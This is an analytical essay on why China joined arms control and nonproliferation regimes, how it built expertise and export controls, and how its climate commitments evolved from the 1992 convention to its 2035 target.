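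The military and the arms industry could not veto a decision either. The leadership overruled the weapons scientists on the test ban, and in late 1997 it stopped cruise missile sales to Iran over the objections of some manufacturers, who lost a good deal of revenue. Ministries could delay a decision or shape its terms, but only the top leaders could settle a serious dispute. The armed forces usually kept the lead on military secrecy. They directed the six or seven officials who drafted China's 1998 defence white paper, which contained little new information.

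### Foreign teachers and foundation money

American scientists and universities trained much of the first generation of Chinese specialists. In the early 1980s, Stanford University began inviting Chinese officials for a year of research, and it had hosted more than 20 by 2000. The US National Academy of Sciences began regular talks with Chinese weapons scientists in 1988. Chinese attendance grew from eight experts at the first meeting to 28 at the third, in 1992.

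The largest meetings were the conferences that Chinese institutes held every two years with ISODARCO, the International School on Disarmament and Research on Conflicts, based in Rome. One of the Chinese organisers was the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics, which helps to design China's nuclear warheads. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton University, helped it apply to the MacArthur Foundation for a grant, which helped to pay for the first conference in 1988. Medeiros counted the participants:

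| Year | Chinese participants | Foreign participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 58 | 8 |
| 1992 | 85 | 24 |
| 2000 | 97 | 50 |

The later careers of people who studied abroad are better evidence of influence than attendance is. Several of Stanford's visitors went home and founded the first arms control programmes at their institutes. Two of von Hippel's first visitors, Shen Dingli and Li Bin, became leading specialists, and the Ploughshares Foundation paid for research materials and travel. From 1999 the Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California taught four diplomats a year from the Foreign Ministry's new department, and some of them later led the department's divisions. Medeiros worked for the centre, so his favourable view of its programme is not independent.

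Chinese specialists did not always become more willing to accept American proposals as they learned more. Scientists from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of missile defence, explained to Chinese engineers how new defences could undermine existing arms treaties. The engineers then pressed the Foreign Ministry to take up the issue. By the end of the 1990s, Chinese diplomats were campaigning against American missile defences and blocking progress in Geneva until the United States agreed to negotiate on weapons in space.

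### The weapons laboratories

Contacts between American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists began almost by accident. Hecker recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that in January 1979 Harold Agnew, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had dinner in Washington with a Chinese physicist he knew only as K.C. Wang. Agnew did not know that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first bomb. The dinner led to an invitation to China, and after leaving Los Alamos, Agnew became the first Westerner to visit the Lop Nor test site. He brought back rock samples because American scientists wanted to know how the ground there would transmit the shock of an explosion.

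A formal programme followed in 1995, after the State Department asked the American weapons laboratories to work with Chinese scientists on arms control. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) reports that the United States sent no money to China and that each side contributed its own staff and equipment. Their main project was a system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material, which they planned to demonstrate near Beijing in July 1998. The Chinese supplied the laboratory, the nuclear material and the measuring instruments, and the Americans supplied sensors and software.

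Both sides were careful about secrets. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of the seismic signals from mining in the two countries. The Chinese institute that had run the nuclear tests declined because it feared the data could reveal the size of past explosions. The study could have helped analysts tell mine blasts from nuclear tests. This is still difficult, which hampers efforts to judge the American accusation about June 2020.

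The exchanges ended after the Cox committee of the US Congress alleged in 1999 that China had stolen warhead designs. Congress then sharply restricted foreigners' access to the laboratories. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* disputes the committee's suggestion that meetings between weapons scientists were uncontrolled, and argues that the suspension set back arms control just as the work was starting to produce results. Prindle, who managed Sandia National Laboratories' part of the programme, also describes close oversight by an interagency group that included the State Department and the Pentagon. Neither account settles whether China stole designs by other means. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang called for the exchanges to resume, starting with less sensitive work, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions*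 (2014).

Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, believes that cooperation helped China become a responsible nuclear state. He took part in that cooperation, so he has reason to think well of it. He also notes that China is moving towards an arsenal close in strength to those of Russia and the United States, which cooperation did not prevent.

### Whether the experts or the leaders came first

The dates mostly support the view that the leaders decided to take part first and built up the expert staff afterward. China took its seat in Geneva two years before it had a disarmament division. Its nuclear industry began studying safeguards when China negotiated nuclear cooperation agreements and joined the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Foreign Ministry set up its separate department after China had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention and had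 signed the test ban. Medeiros himself says expertise grew largely in reaction to outside demands.

Some evidence suggests that experts influenced decisions. The American physicist Richard Garwin apparently helped persuade China's warhead designers to support NPT membership by arguing that proliferation was dangerous. This may have removed one source of opposition, but the account is second-hand, and these scientists had only recently taken up arms control. American scientists also argued to their Chinese counterparts that peaceful nuclear explosions had brought the Soviet Union little economic benefit. But China kept demanding an exemption for such explosions until the last months of the test ban talks, so there is little sign that the argument was decisive.

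Missile exports are a better test, because expertise grew there while policy changed much less. After the United States imposed sanctions in 1991, engineers at the institute that built China's surface-to-surface missiles formed a group to study the missile regime, and they advised the diplomats who dealt with Washington. Also in 1991, aerospace exporters set up a network to analyse foreign arms markets and the regime's rules. Medeiros concludes that the exporters mainly wanted to sell as much as the rules allowed. Despite this understanding of the regime, China's record on missiles stayed much worse than on nuclear exports.

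Medeiros explains the difference mainly by whether Chinese leaders accepted a rule as legitimate and, to a lesser extent, by what they wanted from other governments. He finds that administrative capacity affected China's ability to comply more than its willingness. The missile case fits this well. Still, specialists could affect the terms of an agreement once the leaders wanted one. For example, the compromise over votes for test ban inspections depended on detailed work by Chinese negotiators.

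### An office to keep the promise

China's leaders could not examine each shipment themselves to enforce their promises to restrain exports. When China made its safeguards pledge in 1984, it had no working licensing system to hold its companies to the pledge, and it still had none when the ring magnets reached Pakistan.

China wrote most of the missing rules in 1997 and 1998. Besides the nuclear regulations, it issued controls on chemical exports in August 1997 and June 1998 and on military goods in October 1997, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*. A Chinese ambassador also told the Zangger Committee that officials could refuse to license an unlisted item if it might contribute to proliferation, according to a text published by the Acronym Institute. President Bill Clinton certified China's nuclear conduct on 12 January 1998,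 according to the State Department's *China's Record on Nuclear Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (1998). China did not publish its rules on dual-use nuclear goods until June 1998, so Washington relied on a promise for that part of the system.

Licensing officials also needed technical advice. In August 1997 American laboratory scientists held a workshop in Beijing on how they reviewed export applications and trained customs officers. Eighteen Chinese weapons scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang, in the south-west, to attend. "The government has to listen to us," one Chinese representative said, according to Prindle. He wanted a similar role for his academy because its members knew which technologies were critical.

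A wider government reorganisation then disrupted the new system. It began in autumn 1997 and was still going on two years later, according to *The Impact of Government Restructuring on Chinese Nuclear Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (Hsu, 1999). In 1998 the government abolished the chemical industry ministry and the committee that coordinated arms exports, both of which had helped run export controls. It also separated the nuclear and aerospace regulators from the corporations that profited from exports, which removed a conflict of interest. But Gill and Medeiros found officials unsure who was now responsible for what, and warned that illegal sales could slip through. Economic reform had meanwhile created thousands of trading companies, and the government lacked the resources to inform all of them of the rules. Officials still depended on foreign intelligence to find suspect deals, as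 they had in early 1998 with the uranium-conversion chemical for Iran.

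## How scholars explain China's turn towards these regimes

Chinese specialists could shape the terms of an agreement, but the top leaders decided whether to join. Scholars give four main explanations for those leaders' decisions: rules that required little sacrifice from China, American pressure and rewards, concern for China's standing abroad, and payment. These motives often favored the same decision, so a decision that fits one explanation usually fits another. Each explanation is therefore most useful where it implies that China would not have done a particular thing.

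### Rules that cost China little

The simplest explanation is material interest. A government joins when a rule requires little of it or restrains its rivals more, and refuses when the rule would reduce its power. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, leaned towards this view in a 1996 article, *Learning versus Adaptation*. He found more evidence that Chinese officials had adjusted their tactics than that they had come to think differently about security.

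China's nuclear diplomacy supports his argument. Gill and Medeiros point out that the treaties keeping nuclear weapons out of space, off the seabed and away from Antarctica placed no real limit on China's arsenal. In the early 1980s, China said it would consider joining talks on nuclear reductions once the United States and the Soviet Union had halved their arsenals. By 1988 it wanted "drastic" or "substantial" cuts instead, without giving a figure, so nobody could show that the superpowers had met the condition.

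If interest explains China's decisions, China should never accept a binding limit on a weapons programme that its armed forces still want to develop. The nuclear test ban comes close to refuting this explanation, because China's leaders signed it over the objections of their own weapons scientists. A defender can answer that the United States and Russia also signed, and that neither has announced a test since. Gill and Medeiros also allow for some long-term gain in China's relative security. But "interest" has to mean military and economic gains and losses, because if it also included a good reputation, any decision would fit the explanation.

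### American pressure and reward

Medeiros makes the fullest case for American influence. He compares the nuclear and missile disputes from 1980 to 2001, using more than 40 interviews with Chinese officials and scholars and more than 30 on the American side. The American tools he examines include trade and technology, sanctions, summit meetings and public criticism. He sets out five steps by which China's policy developed, and its nuclear policy followed them fairly closely:

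1. Accept the principle of non-proliferation, as Premier Zhao Ziyang did in Washington in 1984.
2. Join treaties and limit exports, as China did with the NPT in 1992.
3. Comply, and limit exports further, as in the May 1996 pledge on unsafeguarded plants.
4. Write the promises into export-control regulations, as in 1997.
5. Support the regime internationally, as at the NPT review conference in 2000.

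Medeiros calls the sequence "notional", and China did not follow it in other fields. China issued its first export rules for chemicals covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1995, two years before it ratified the convention. It made pledges on missiles and eventually wrote regulations, but never accepted that missile sales were wrong in themselves.

His claim about American influence is narrow. He finds that American policy had no influence on China's decisions to join the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. It hastened changes already under way when China joined the IAEA and the Zangger Committee and when it wrote its nuclear export rules. He judges that only a few commitments would probably not have happened without Washington: the missile pledges, the end of nuclear cooperation with Iran and of certain cruise missile sales to it, and controls on more chemicals than the convention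 lists. So the theory mainly concerns what China did after joining, and promises that went beyond any treaty.

One objection is that China was opening to the world and would have accepted these rules without American pressure. Medeiros accepts much of this argument for the IAEA and the NPT, but finds that almost no one besides the United States pressed China on missiles. Israel probably helped persuade China to cancel a sale of M-9 missiles to Syria, but only the United States imposed sanctions.

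The difference between nuclear and missile exports is harder for Medeiros's theory to explain. The United States pressed China on both for years but got much more on nuclear exports, so pressure alone can't account for the difference. He thinks the main reason is that Chinese leaders accepted the norm against spreading nuclear weapons but did not extend it to missiles. The United States also used more threats and fewer rewards on missiles. Medeiros chose his two main cases partly because Washington had concentrated on them and Chinese policy had changed most there. He left out chemical exports for lack of space and good data. This selection probably makes American influence look larger than it was across all the regimes.

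If the theory is right, Chinese restraint should weaken when relations with Washington do. There is some evidence that it does. Medeiros found that American plans for missile defence led China to go back on some of its bilateral missile pledges. *A Plum for a Peach?* (2026) makes a similar argument about North Korea's nuclear programme, with Taiwan as the thing China wants in return. "Assurance" here means that Washington opposes any one-sided change in Taiwan's position, keeps its ties with the island unofficial and supports a peaceful settlement that both sides accept. The article divides the record into four periods:

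- **1993–1996:** The North Korean nuclear crisis ended before the Taiwan Strait crisis began, so China had no occasion to trade one for the other.
- **2002–2008:** China put pressure on North Korea while Washington opposed moves towards independence by Taiwan's leader, Chen Shui-bian.
- **2009–2017:** Taiwan was calmer, American assurance was high, and Chinese pressure on North Korea reached its peak.
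- **2018–2024:** China saw American support for Taiwan as part of an effort to contain it, and began to shield North Korea from sanctions and condemnation.

The pattern fits, but it covers only four periods, and nearly everything in US-China relations, including trade, got worse after 2018, so it is hard to tell whether Taiwan or the wider rivalry changed China's mind. Medeiros found that American arms sales to Taiwan did the most to undermine China's missile pledges, but the article's definition of assurance does not mention arms sales.

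### Reputation and persuasion

By 2008 Johnston had come to think that explanations based on material interest left too much out. In *Social States*, he asks how a government might come to cooperate when doing so does not add to its power. He distinguishes three ways officials who take part in an institution can change what their country does.

In imitation, which Johnston calls mimicking, a newcomer copies what others do because their way seems safe. The newcomer need not agree with the practice or expect praise for it. His main example is the Conference on Disarmament, where China took up the habits of an established delegation.

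Social influence works through praise and shame. Officials may still think a rule is bad for their country, but they accept it because they want approval or fear isolation. Johnston bases this argument on the test ban and the 1996 landmine rules under the convention on inhumane weapons. The timing of the test ban supports his case, since China signed after it had become the only country still testing and was facing complaints from developing countries, among others.

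Persuasion changes what officials believe, so they would support a rule even if nobody were watching. Johnston looked for this in the ASEAN Regional Forum, where Asian and Pacific governments discuss security. Chinese participants in the forum began to argue at home for cooperative security.

Imitation, social influence and persuasion are hard to separate in practice. In August 1995 the ASEAN Regional Forum encouraged its members to publish statements of their defence policy. Australia, Japan, South Korea and several others already did so, and Thailand and Malaysia had recently started. Three months later China published a 34-page white paper on arms control, most of which was already public. China may have been imitating other members. Gill and Medeiros attribute the paper largely to China's concern for its image among its neighbours, which would make it a case of social influence. The American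 defence secretary, William Perry, had also been asking for more openness since 1994. Persuasion is the least likely of the three explanations because the paper disclosed so little new information.

The evidence for persuasion is also the weakest overall. *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought* (Olson, 2012), a review of Johnston's book, reports that he interviewed officials in China, the United States and Canada between 1996 and 2001, all anonymously. An official who praises cooperative security to a foreign professor may believe in it, or may be saying what the professor hopes to hear. China's conduct on military openness suggests that any change of belief was shallow. It stopped reporting its arms trade to the United Nations register for 1997 and 1998, in protest at American entries listing exports to Taiwan.

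Johnston names cases that might count against his theory. China has refused to join the treaty banning anti-personnel mines and resisted condemnation over human rights, despite considerable criticism for both. The United States, Russia and India also stayed out of the mine treaty. A government that dislikes being isolated may not mind being criticised alongside other great powers, but this explanation makes the theory harder to test unless researchers specify in advance whose opinion counts.

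In *Status Seekers* (2010), Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko offer another explanation based on status. They argue that a rising power can imitate the leading states to gain entry to their circle, compete with them directly, or seek distinction in some other field. They expect China to contribute more when the leading powers recognise its standing. The missile regime's refusal to admit China at Seoul in 2004 fits this account, since Chinese officials then lost interest in further export-control clubs. The Nuclear Suppliers Group fits much less well. It gave China the recognition that the missile regime withheld, but China went on to build more reactors in Pakistan over American objections.

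### Payment and holding out

The most direct way to bring China into a burdensome agreement is a side payment. On this theory, China refuses to join until other states offer to make up its losses. Zhao and Ortolano's account of the ozone fund is the best example. The theory would be weakened if China accepted heavy losses without compensation, or stayed out when money was available. Both have happened to some degree. China signed the test ban, which offered no money, and the prospect of funding did not speed up its acceptance of the rules on methyl bromide.

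Johnston checked his own cases for payments and sanctions, because either would give China an ordinary reason to cooperate. Olson reports that some payments were on offer but that Johnston considered them unimportant to socialisation. This is mostly convincing for the test ban, but Japan had frozen its grants to China and began talks on new loans once China had signed.

Kastner, Pearson and Rector (2016), in *Invest, Hold Up, or Accept?*, explain when China can demand payment in the first place. They ask two questions about each issue. How well could China manage without the regime? And could the regime work without China? The answers lead to three different strategies, as Kastner and colleagues describe them:

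- If China would do badly without the regime, it invests in it.
- If China would do well enough without it, and others can run it alone, China accepts the arrangement and lets them carry the cost.
- If China would do well enough without it, but others need China, it threatens to withhold support until it gets better terms.

Their later book, *China's Strategic Multilateralism*, frames the first question as a comparison between China's alternatives and those of the established powers, because China's threat to stay out gives it little leverage if those powers can also walk away.

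The ozone talks match the third strategy, because the rich countries could not protect the ozone layer without China, which held out and got the fund. The argument also explains how China could behave so differently in two regimes in the same year without changing its attitude. Its weakness is that whether a country is indispensable is easier to judge afterwards than before. The test ban cannot enter into force without China, and China could have gone on testing, so Kastner and colleagues' argument predicts that it would bargain hard. It did, but it gave up most of its demands and signed.

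### What good compliance can prove

Chinese officials often cite China's record of complying with treaties. By the 1990s, many scholars thought that governments generally complied with the treaties they joined. Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and others argued that governments seldom cheat on purpose, and instead break rules because a treaty is unclear, they lack the capacity to carry it out, or circumstances change. These scholars therefore recommended advice, money and openness, and saw little need for punishment.

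Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that the good compliance record might come from easy treaties. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts about the same number of wrong notes in each and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

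Scholars need to measure what Downs and colleagues call the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes a state depart from what it would have done without one. They show why depth matters with an example of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent. As the agreed tariff cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from keeping the agreement. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to protect a 5 per cent cut, but even a threat to retaliate for ever can protect a cut of only about 37 per cent.

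Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it moves a state from what it would have done without the treaty. Nobody can observe that directly, so they suggest two rough substitutes: what the state was doing when it signed, or the trend beforehand. By either measure, China's 1986 pledge to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere had no depth, because China had already stopped. The Chemical Weapons Convention had little depth if China's declaration that it held no stockpile was true. The ozone treaty was deep because China's use of CFCs was rising fast.

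How much the test ban restrained China depends on how many tests it would have held without the treaty. China held 45 tests in about 32 years, or 1.4 a year. At that rate it would have held some 42 more by now, which would mean the treaty restrained it a great deal. The treaty probably prevented far fewer tests than that, though it did prevent some. The other nuclear powers had already stopped testing, and Chinese designers had asked to finish a programme, not to test for another thirty years.

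China's known failures cluster under rules that required something of it: the ring magnets for Pakistan, the missile parts and the illegal CFC-11. No notable failures are known under the space or Latin American treaties. Downs and colleagues would expect this pattern, but Chayes and Chayes could still be right about the causes. No working export controls restrained the company that supplied the magnets, so that case looks more like weak administration than calculated betrayal. With CFC-11, weak monitoring and good profits both contributed.

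### Which cases separate the explanations

In the table, "yes" means the explanation gives a good reason for what China did, and "no" means it gives no reason or a reason against it. The scores are rough judgements. The last column marks where explanations predict the same outcome.

| Decision | Material interest | US pressure | Status | Side payments | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
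| Joined the Biological Weapons Convention, 1984 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Interest and status |
| Joined the IAEA, 1984 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Interest and, in part, US pressure and status |
| Joined the ozone protocol, 1991 | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Payments and, in part, interest and status |
| Joined the NPT, 1992 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Interest and status |
| Made missile pledges, 1992–2000 | No | Yes | No | Yes | US pressure and payments |
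| Signed the test ban, 1996 | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Status and, in part, interest and payments |
| Promised to stop aid to unsafeguarded plants, 1996 | No | Yes | Partly | No | US pressure and, in part, status |
| Ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Status and, in part, interest and payments |
| Ended nuclear trade with Iran, 1997 | No | Yes | No | Yes | US pressure and payments |
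| Published missile export rules, 2002 | No | Partly | Partly | No | US pressure and status, both in part |
| Has not ratified the test ban | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | All except status |
| Has refused the landmine ban | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | All except status |

The NPT, the case that writers on China's arms control cite most often, is a poor test of whether interest or status explains China's decision to join. Joining required China to give up little and repaired its image, so both explanations fit. The same is true of the Biological Weapons Convention.

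Neither material interest nor respect for a general rule explains why Jiang Zemin gave up nuclear trade with Iran, since the trade was lawful and was earning China money and goodwill. He gave it up because he wanted something from Washington. The effects of American pressure and side payments are harder to separate in this case because both came from the same government. Two other cases make the distinction clearer. In May 1996, China pledged not to assist unsafeguarded nuclear plants mainly to avoid sanctions, and it was offered no new benefit. In the ozone talks, a group of countries provided the money, and Washington was not threatening China over CFCs.

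The test ban treaty provides the strongest evidence both for and against the view that China joins these regimes for status. China signed at a time when it stood alone, and signing brought it most of the approval it could gain from the treaty. Ratifying would have required little more, but China still hasn't done so after thirty years of requests. Concern for reputation seems to have moved China when it was isolated and the world was watching a particular date, but it has done much less to make China follow through.

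### Whether China still minds what others think

Theories that explain China's turn by its concern for status draw mostly on evidence from a period when China was weaker and had recently come out of isolation. As early as 2002, Medeiros noted that China's leaders seemed "increasingly dismissive" of the shame attached to American sanctions. Sanctions also did less damage to China than they once had, so he expected them to become less effective.

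Later scholars have mostly argued that China's concern for its standing has changed focus. Courtney Fung, in *China and Intervention at the UN Security Council* (2019), finds that China cares about its standing with two groups, the other great powers and the developing countries, which do not always want the same thing. Xiaoyu Pu's *Rebranding China* (2019) adds that Beijing sometimes plays down its rank to avoid the burdens that come with it, as when it insists that it is a developing country. If they are right, Beijing may care little about criticism from Washington but still care about complaints from African or Asian governments.

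China probably gave up little reputation by falling silent about the denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula, because the United States, its main critic, had also stopped stressing that goal. According to *A Plum for a Peach?*, China's November 2025 white paper left out the goal, long a fixed part of Chinese policy, and so did China's account of Xi Jinping's visit to North Korea in June 2026. Washington had also dropped the goal from its national security and defence strategies, although it raised it again after the May 2026 summit with Xi. China's silence therefore need not mean that it is indifferent to the old norm.

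Another possible reading, based on Kastner and colleagues' argument, is that China's leaders care about status as much as ever but have less need to make sacrifices for it. As other states find it harder to do without China, it can hold out more often. Another case like the test ban would help show whether this is right, if the treaty required a real sacrifice from China, many states were watching and Washington offered no reward. China has accepted no new treaty limit on its own nuclear forces since 1996, but the other recognised nuclear powers have not agreed on one for it to join.

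## Climate: from no obligations to self-set targets, 1990 to today

Coal supplied about three-quarters of China's energy in 1990, so a binding limit on carbon dioxide would have cost the country far more than giving up CFCs. China has never accepted such a limit. It became the world's largest emitter in about 2006 and now produces over 30 per cent of all greenhouse gases, according to Arab News' *China sees fastest emissions drop since COVID-19 due to Mideast war* (2026).

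### The bargain of 1992

Formal talks on a climate convention began in February 1991. China negotiated alongside the Group of 77 (G77), the main bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, though it does not regard itself as a member. In June 1991, days after joining the Montreal Protocol, China hosted ministers from 41 developing countries in Beijing. They declared that developed countries bore the main responsibility for damage to the global environment and should pay poorer countries to help repair it.

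Nearly all the bloc's members agreed that industrial countries should act first, so China could defend its own interest as a common cause. They disagreed about much else. Small island states, for example, wanted deep cuts quickly, while oil exporters wanted none.

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments adopted in May 1992, sets out the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". It applies this principle through two lists. The industrial countries and the former Soviet bloc, listed in Annex I, had to adopt policies to limit their emissions. The richer ones, also listed in Annex II, had to provide money as well. China was on neither list. Like every member, it had to measure its emissions and report what it was doing about them, but it did not have to reduce them. The convention also states that how far developing countries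 carry out their commitments will depend on the finance and technology they receive, much as the London amendment to the ozone treaty does.

The convention set no income level at which a country would join either list, and moving a country requires its consent. China could therefore become much richer without taking on new duties.

In 1995 the members agreed to negotiate emission limits for Annex I states and to add no new commitments for anyone else. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 to oppose any agreement that bound the United States but not developing countries. At Kyoto that December, China, India and others blocked even an article that would have let developing countries take on limits voluntarily. The Kyoto Protocol required industrial states to cut their emissions by an average of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels in 2008–2012. China approved it in 2002. President George W.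 Bush had rejected it a year earlier, partly because it exempted China and India.

In 1990 the exemption was easy to defend, because the average American emitted about 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and the average Chinese person about two. But China's total emissions had almost quadrupled by 2012, and soon afterwards its emissions per person matched the European Union's.

### Selling emission cuts

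Kyoto also gave China a source of income. Under its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a project in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that it kept out of the air. A government or company with a Kyoto limit could buy the credit and emit one more tonne at home.

To earn credits, a developer had to estimate what emissions would have been without the project and show that the project needed the income from credits to go ahead. An accredited auditor checked the plan, a UN board registered it, and an auditor later verified the results. For example, a Chinese wind farm that produced 110,000 megawatt-hours a year and replaced coal power that emitted 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour would earn 99,000 credits a year, worth about €1 million at €10 each.

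China received about 60 per cent of the credits issued by the end of 2012. According to the World Bank's market reports, it supplied 73 per cent of the volume in new contracts in 2007 and 84 per cent in 2008. Contracts worldwide were worth about $6.5 billion in 2008, so if Chinese sellers got average prices, their share was about $5.5 billion. Much of that was for future delivery, and prices collapsed after 2011, so sellers may have received less. The Chinese government took 65 per cent of the revenue from destroying HFC-23, the by-product that some factories had made more of to earn credits, but 2 per cent of the revenue from renewable energy projects.

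The mechanism could not lower world emissions by itself, because each credit allowed someone else to emit more. If a project would have gone ahead anyway, its credits raised emissions. In 2009 the UN board rejected several wind farms in China because it suspected that Chinese officials had lowered the price paid for the farms' electricity to make the projects look unprofitable without credits.

China has let outsiders check some of its emissions, despite the common view that it will not. Thousands of Chinese CDM projects accepted outside auditors because they could not sell credits without them.

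### Copenhagen, 2009

In November 2009, shortly before the UN climate conference in Copenhagen, China promised to cut its carbon intensity by 40 to 45 per cent between 2005 and 2020. Carbon intensity is the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output, so it can fall while total emissions rise. If an economy grows by 8 per cent a year for 15 years, its output reaches 3.17 times the starting level. The pledge then allows the following emissions, relative to 2005:

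- **45 per cent cut in intensity:** 3.17 × 0.55 = 1.74 times
- **40 per cent cut in intensity:** 3.17 × 0.60 = 1.90 times

China could therefore have kept its promise while emitting 74 to 90 per cent more. Premier Wen Jiabao told the conference that intensity had already fallen by 46 per cent between 1990 and 2005. The pledge was shallow by the test Downs and colleagues propose, which compares a commitment with the earlier trend. It still required some effort, because intensity had risen for a few years after 2002. China later reported that it had cut intensity by 48.4 per cent by 2020.

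American negotiators wanted other countries to be able to check such claims. China refused outside verification of measures it paid for itself because it considered this an intrusion on its sovereignty. President Barack Obama settled the wording with Wen and the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa. Developing countries would check their own measures and report every two years, followed by "international consultations and analysis" that respected their sovereignty. Only measures with foreign funding would face international verification, a distinction China had already accepted under the CDM.

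China's image suffered most from a dispute over long-term emissions targets. European leaders wanted the text to say that the world would halve its emissions by 2050 and that developed countries would cut theirs by 80 per cent. Ed Miliband, Britain's climate secretary, wrote that China had vetoed both figures. Mark Lynas, a writer who was in the final talks as an adviser to the Maldives, gave a similar account. Wen had sent a deputy foreign minister to those talks.

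China had a practical reason to reject emissions targets that seemed to bind only other countries. Together, the targets would have implied a cap on China. Suppose rich and developing countries each emit 50 units. If the world halves its total of 100 and rich countries cut their 50 to 10, developing countries have 40 left, less than they already emit.

China was not the only obstacle to the stronger agreement that Miliband and Lynas both wanted. The United States offered to cut emissions by about 17 per cent from 2005 levels, which was only a few per cent below 1990 levels, and Congress had not approved the offer. But small island states and some African governments also wanted more than China would accept, and China could not dismiss their complaints as Western pressure. After several governments objected to the resulting Copenhagen Accord, the conference only "took note" of it.

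### What changed by 2014

Meanwhile, coal smoke had become a political problem at home. In January 2013, fine-particle levels in Beijing's air exceeded 30 times the World Health Organization's daily guideline. The government issued a national clean-air plan that September, and in March 2014 Premier Li Keqiang declared "war" on pollution. Burning less coal would improve the air in Chinese cities whatever other countries did, so China now had a domestic reason to limit emissions.

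China also had more clean-energy equipment to sell. Its companies had become the largest makers of solar panels, and from 2010 it had more wind power than any other country. When the United States and the European Union restricted imports of Chinese panels in 2012 and 2013, the Chinese government expanded the market at home. Climate rules that favoured clean energy would now help a large Chinese industry.

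On 12 November 2014 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama announced their climate targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28 per cent below the 2005 level by 2025. China would stop its carbon dioxide emissions from rising by around 2030 and get about 20 per cent of its energy from non-fossil sources by then. The White House said the energy target required 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of new low-carbon power capacity, more than the capacity of all China's coal plants at the time.

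China had never before promised that its total emissions would stop growing. It is less clear how much extra effort the promise required. Researchers at MIT and Tsinghua University had projected that emissions would level off between 2030 and 2040 if China continued its existing efforts, and between 2025 and 2035 with stronger ones. The joint announcement also reassured each government that its main rival would act.

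### Why Paris suited China

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 was much closer to what China had wanted at Copenhagen than to what its critics had wanted.

| Issue | China's position in 2009 | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Each developing country chooses its own | Every country chooses its own and submits a new one every five years |
| Checking | No outside verification of self-funded measures | Reports every two years and expert review, with flexibility for developing countries that need it |
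| Failure to meet a target | No international penalty | A "non-punitive" committee that helps countries comply |
| Money | Developed countries must pay | Developed countries must pay; others may do so voluntarily |

The Paris Agreement obliges a country to submit a target and take measures towards it, but not to achieve it. The Kyoto Protocol required a country that missed its limit to make up the shortfall plus 30 per cent.

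The United States, like China, wanted countries to set their own targets. Obama could not expect the Senate to approve a treaty with binding targets, so his negotiators insisted on self-set ones. The terms suited China, but that does not show that China dictated them.

China did make concessions. The Paris Agreement does not use the 1992 convention's lists of countries, and it puts all countries into one system of reporting and review. Countries are also expected to make each new target go further than the last. The reporting matters because outsiders had lacked reliable figures on China. Its first two national inventories under the convention covered only 1994 and 2005. In 2015 new official data showed that China had been burning up to 17 per cent more coal a year than the government had reported.

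### Staying when Washington left

Xi and Obama together gave the UN secretary-general their documents ratifying the Paris Agreement in Hangzhou on 3 September 2016. To take effect, the agreement needed at least 55 parties that produced at least 55 per cent of world emissions. China and the United States produced about 38 per cent. The agreement took effect on 4 November. The two countries had also ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on the same day as each other, but the Paris Agreement soon provided a better test of whether China's participation depended on Washington's.

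In June 2017 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. China stayed and kept its targets. In September 2020, two months before the American withdrawal took effect, Xi promised that China would peak its emissions before 2030 and reach carbon neutrality before 2060. The United States rejoined in 2021 and has since left again under Trump, while China has remained in the talks, as News.at's *COP31* notes.

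American participation therefore helped bring China into the agreement but was not necessary to keep it there. China's missile pledges were different, because China tied them to its relations with Washington. Staying in the agreement is only moderate evidence of China's commitment, since the agreement let China set its own targets and Chinese clean-energy companies gained from the transition.

### The target for 2035

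In September 2025 Xi announced that China would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to 7–10 per cent below their peak by 2035. This was China's first promise of an absolute cut, and it covers all greenhouse gases. Xi also said that by 2035 China would get over 30 per cent of its energy from non-fossil sources and have 3,600 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity, figures that Global Times' *What are Western media concealing by shifting the climate spotlight to China?* (2026) cites in China's defence.

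The announcement did not say when the peak would come or how high it would be. China would benefit from a higher peak, at least on paper, because the target would then allow more emissions in 2035. If emissions peak at 100 units, the target allows 90 to 93 in 2035. If they peak at 105, it allows about 94 to 98.

Outside analysts mostly judged the target too weak. Climate Action Tracker, which compares national pledges, expected China to meet it under existing policies. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a think tank, had called for a cut of about 30 per cent to be consistent with the Paris temperature goals. Wopke Hoekstra, the EU's climate commissioner, called the target "clearly disappointing".

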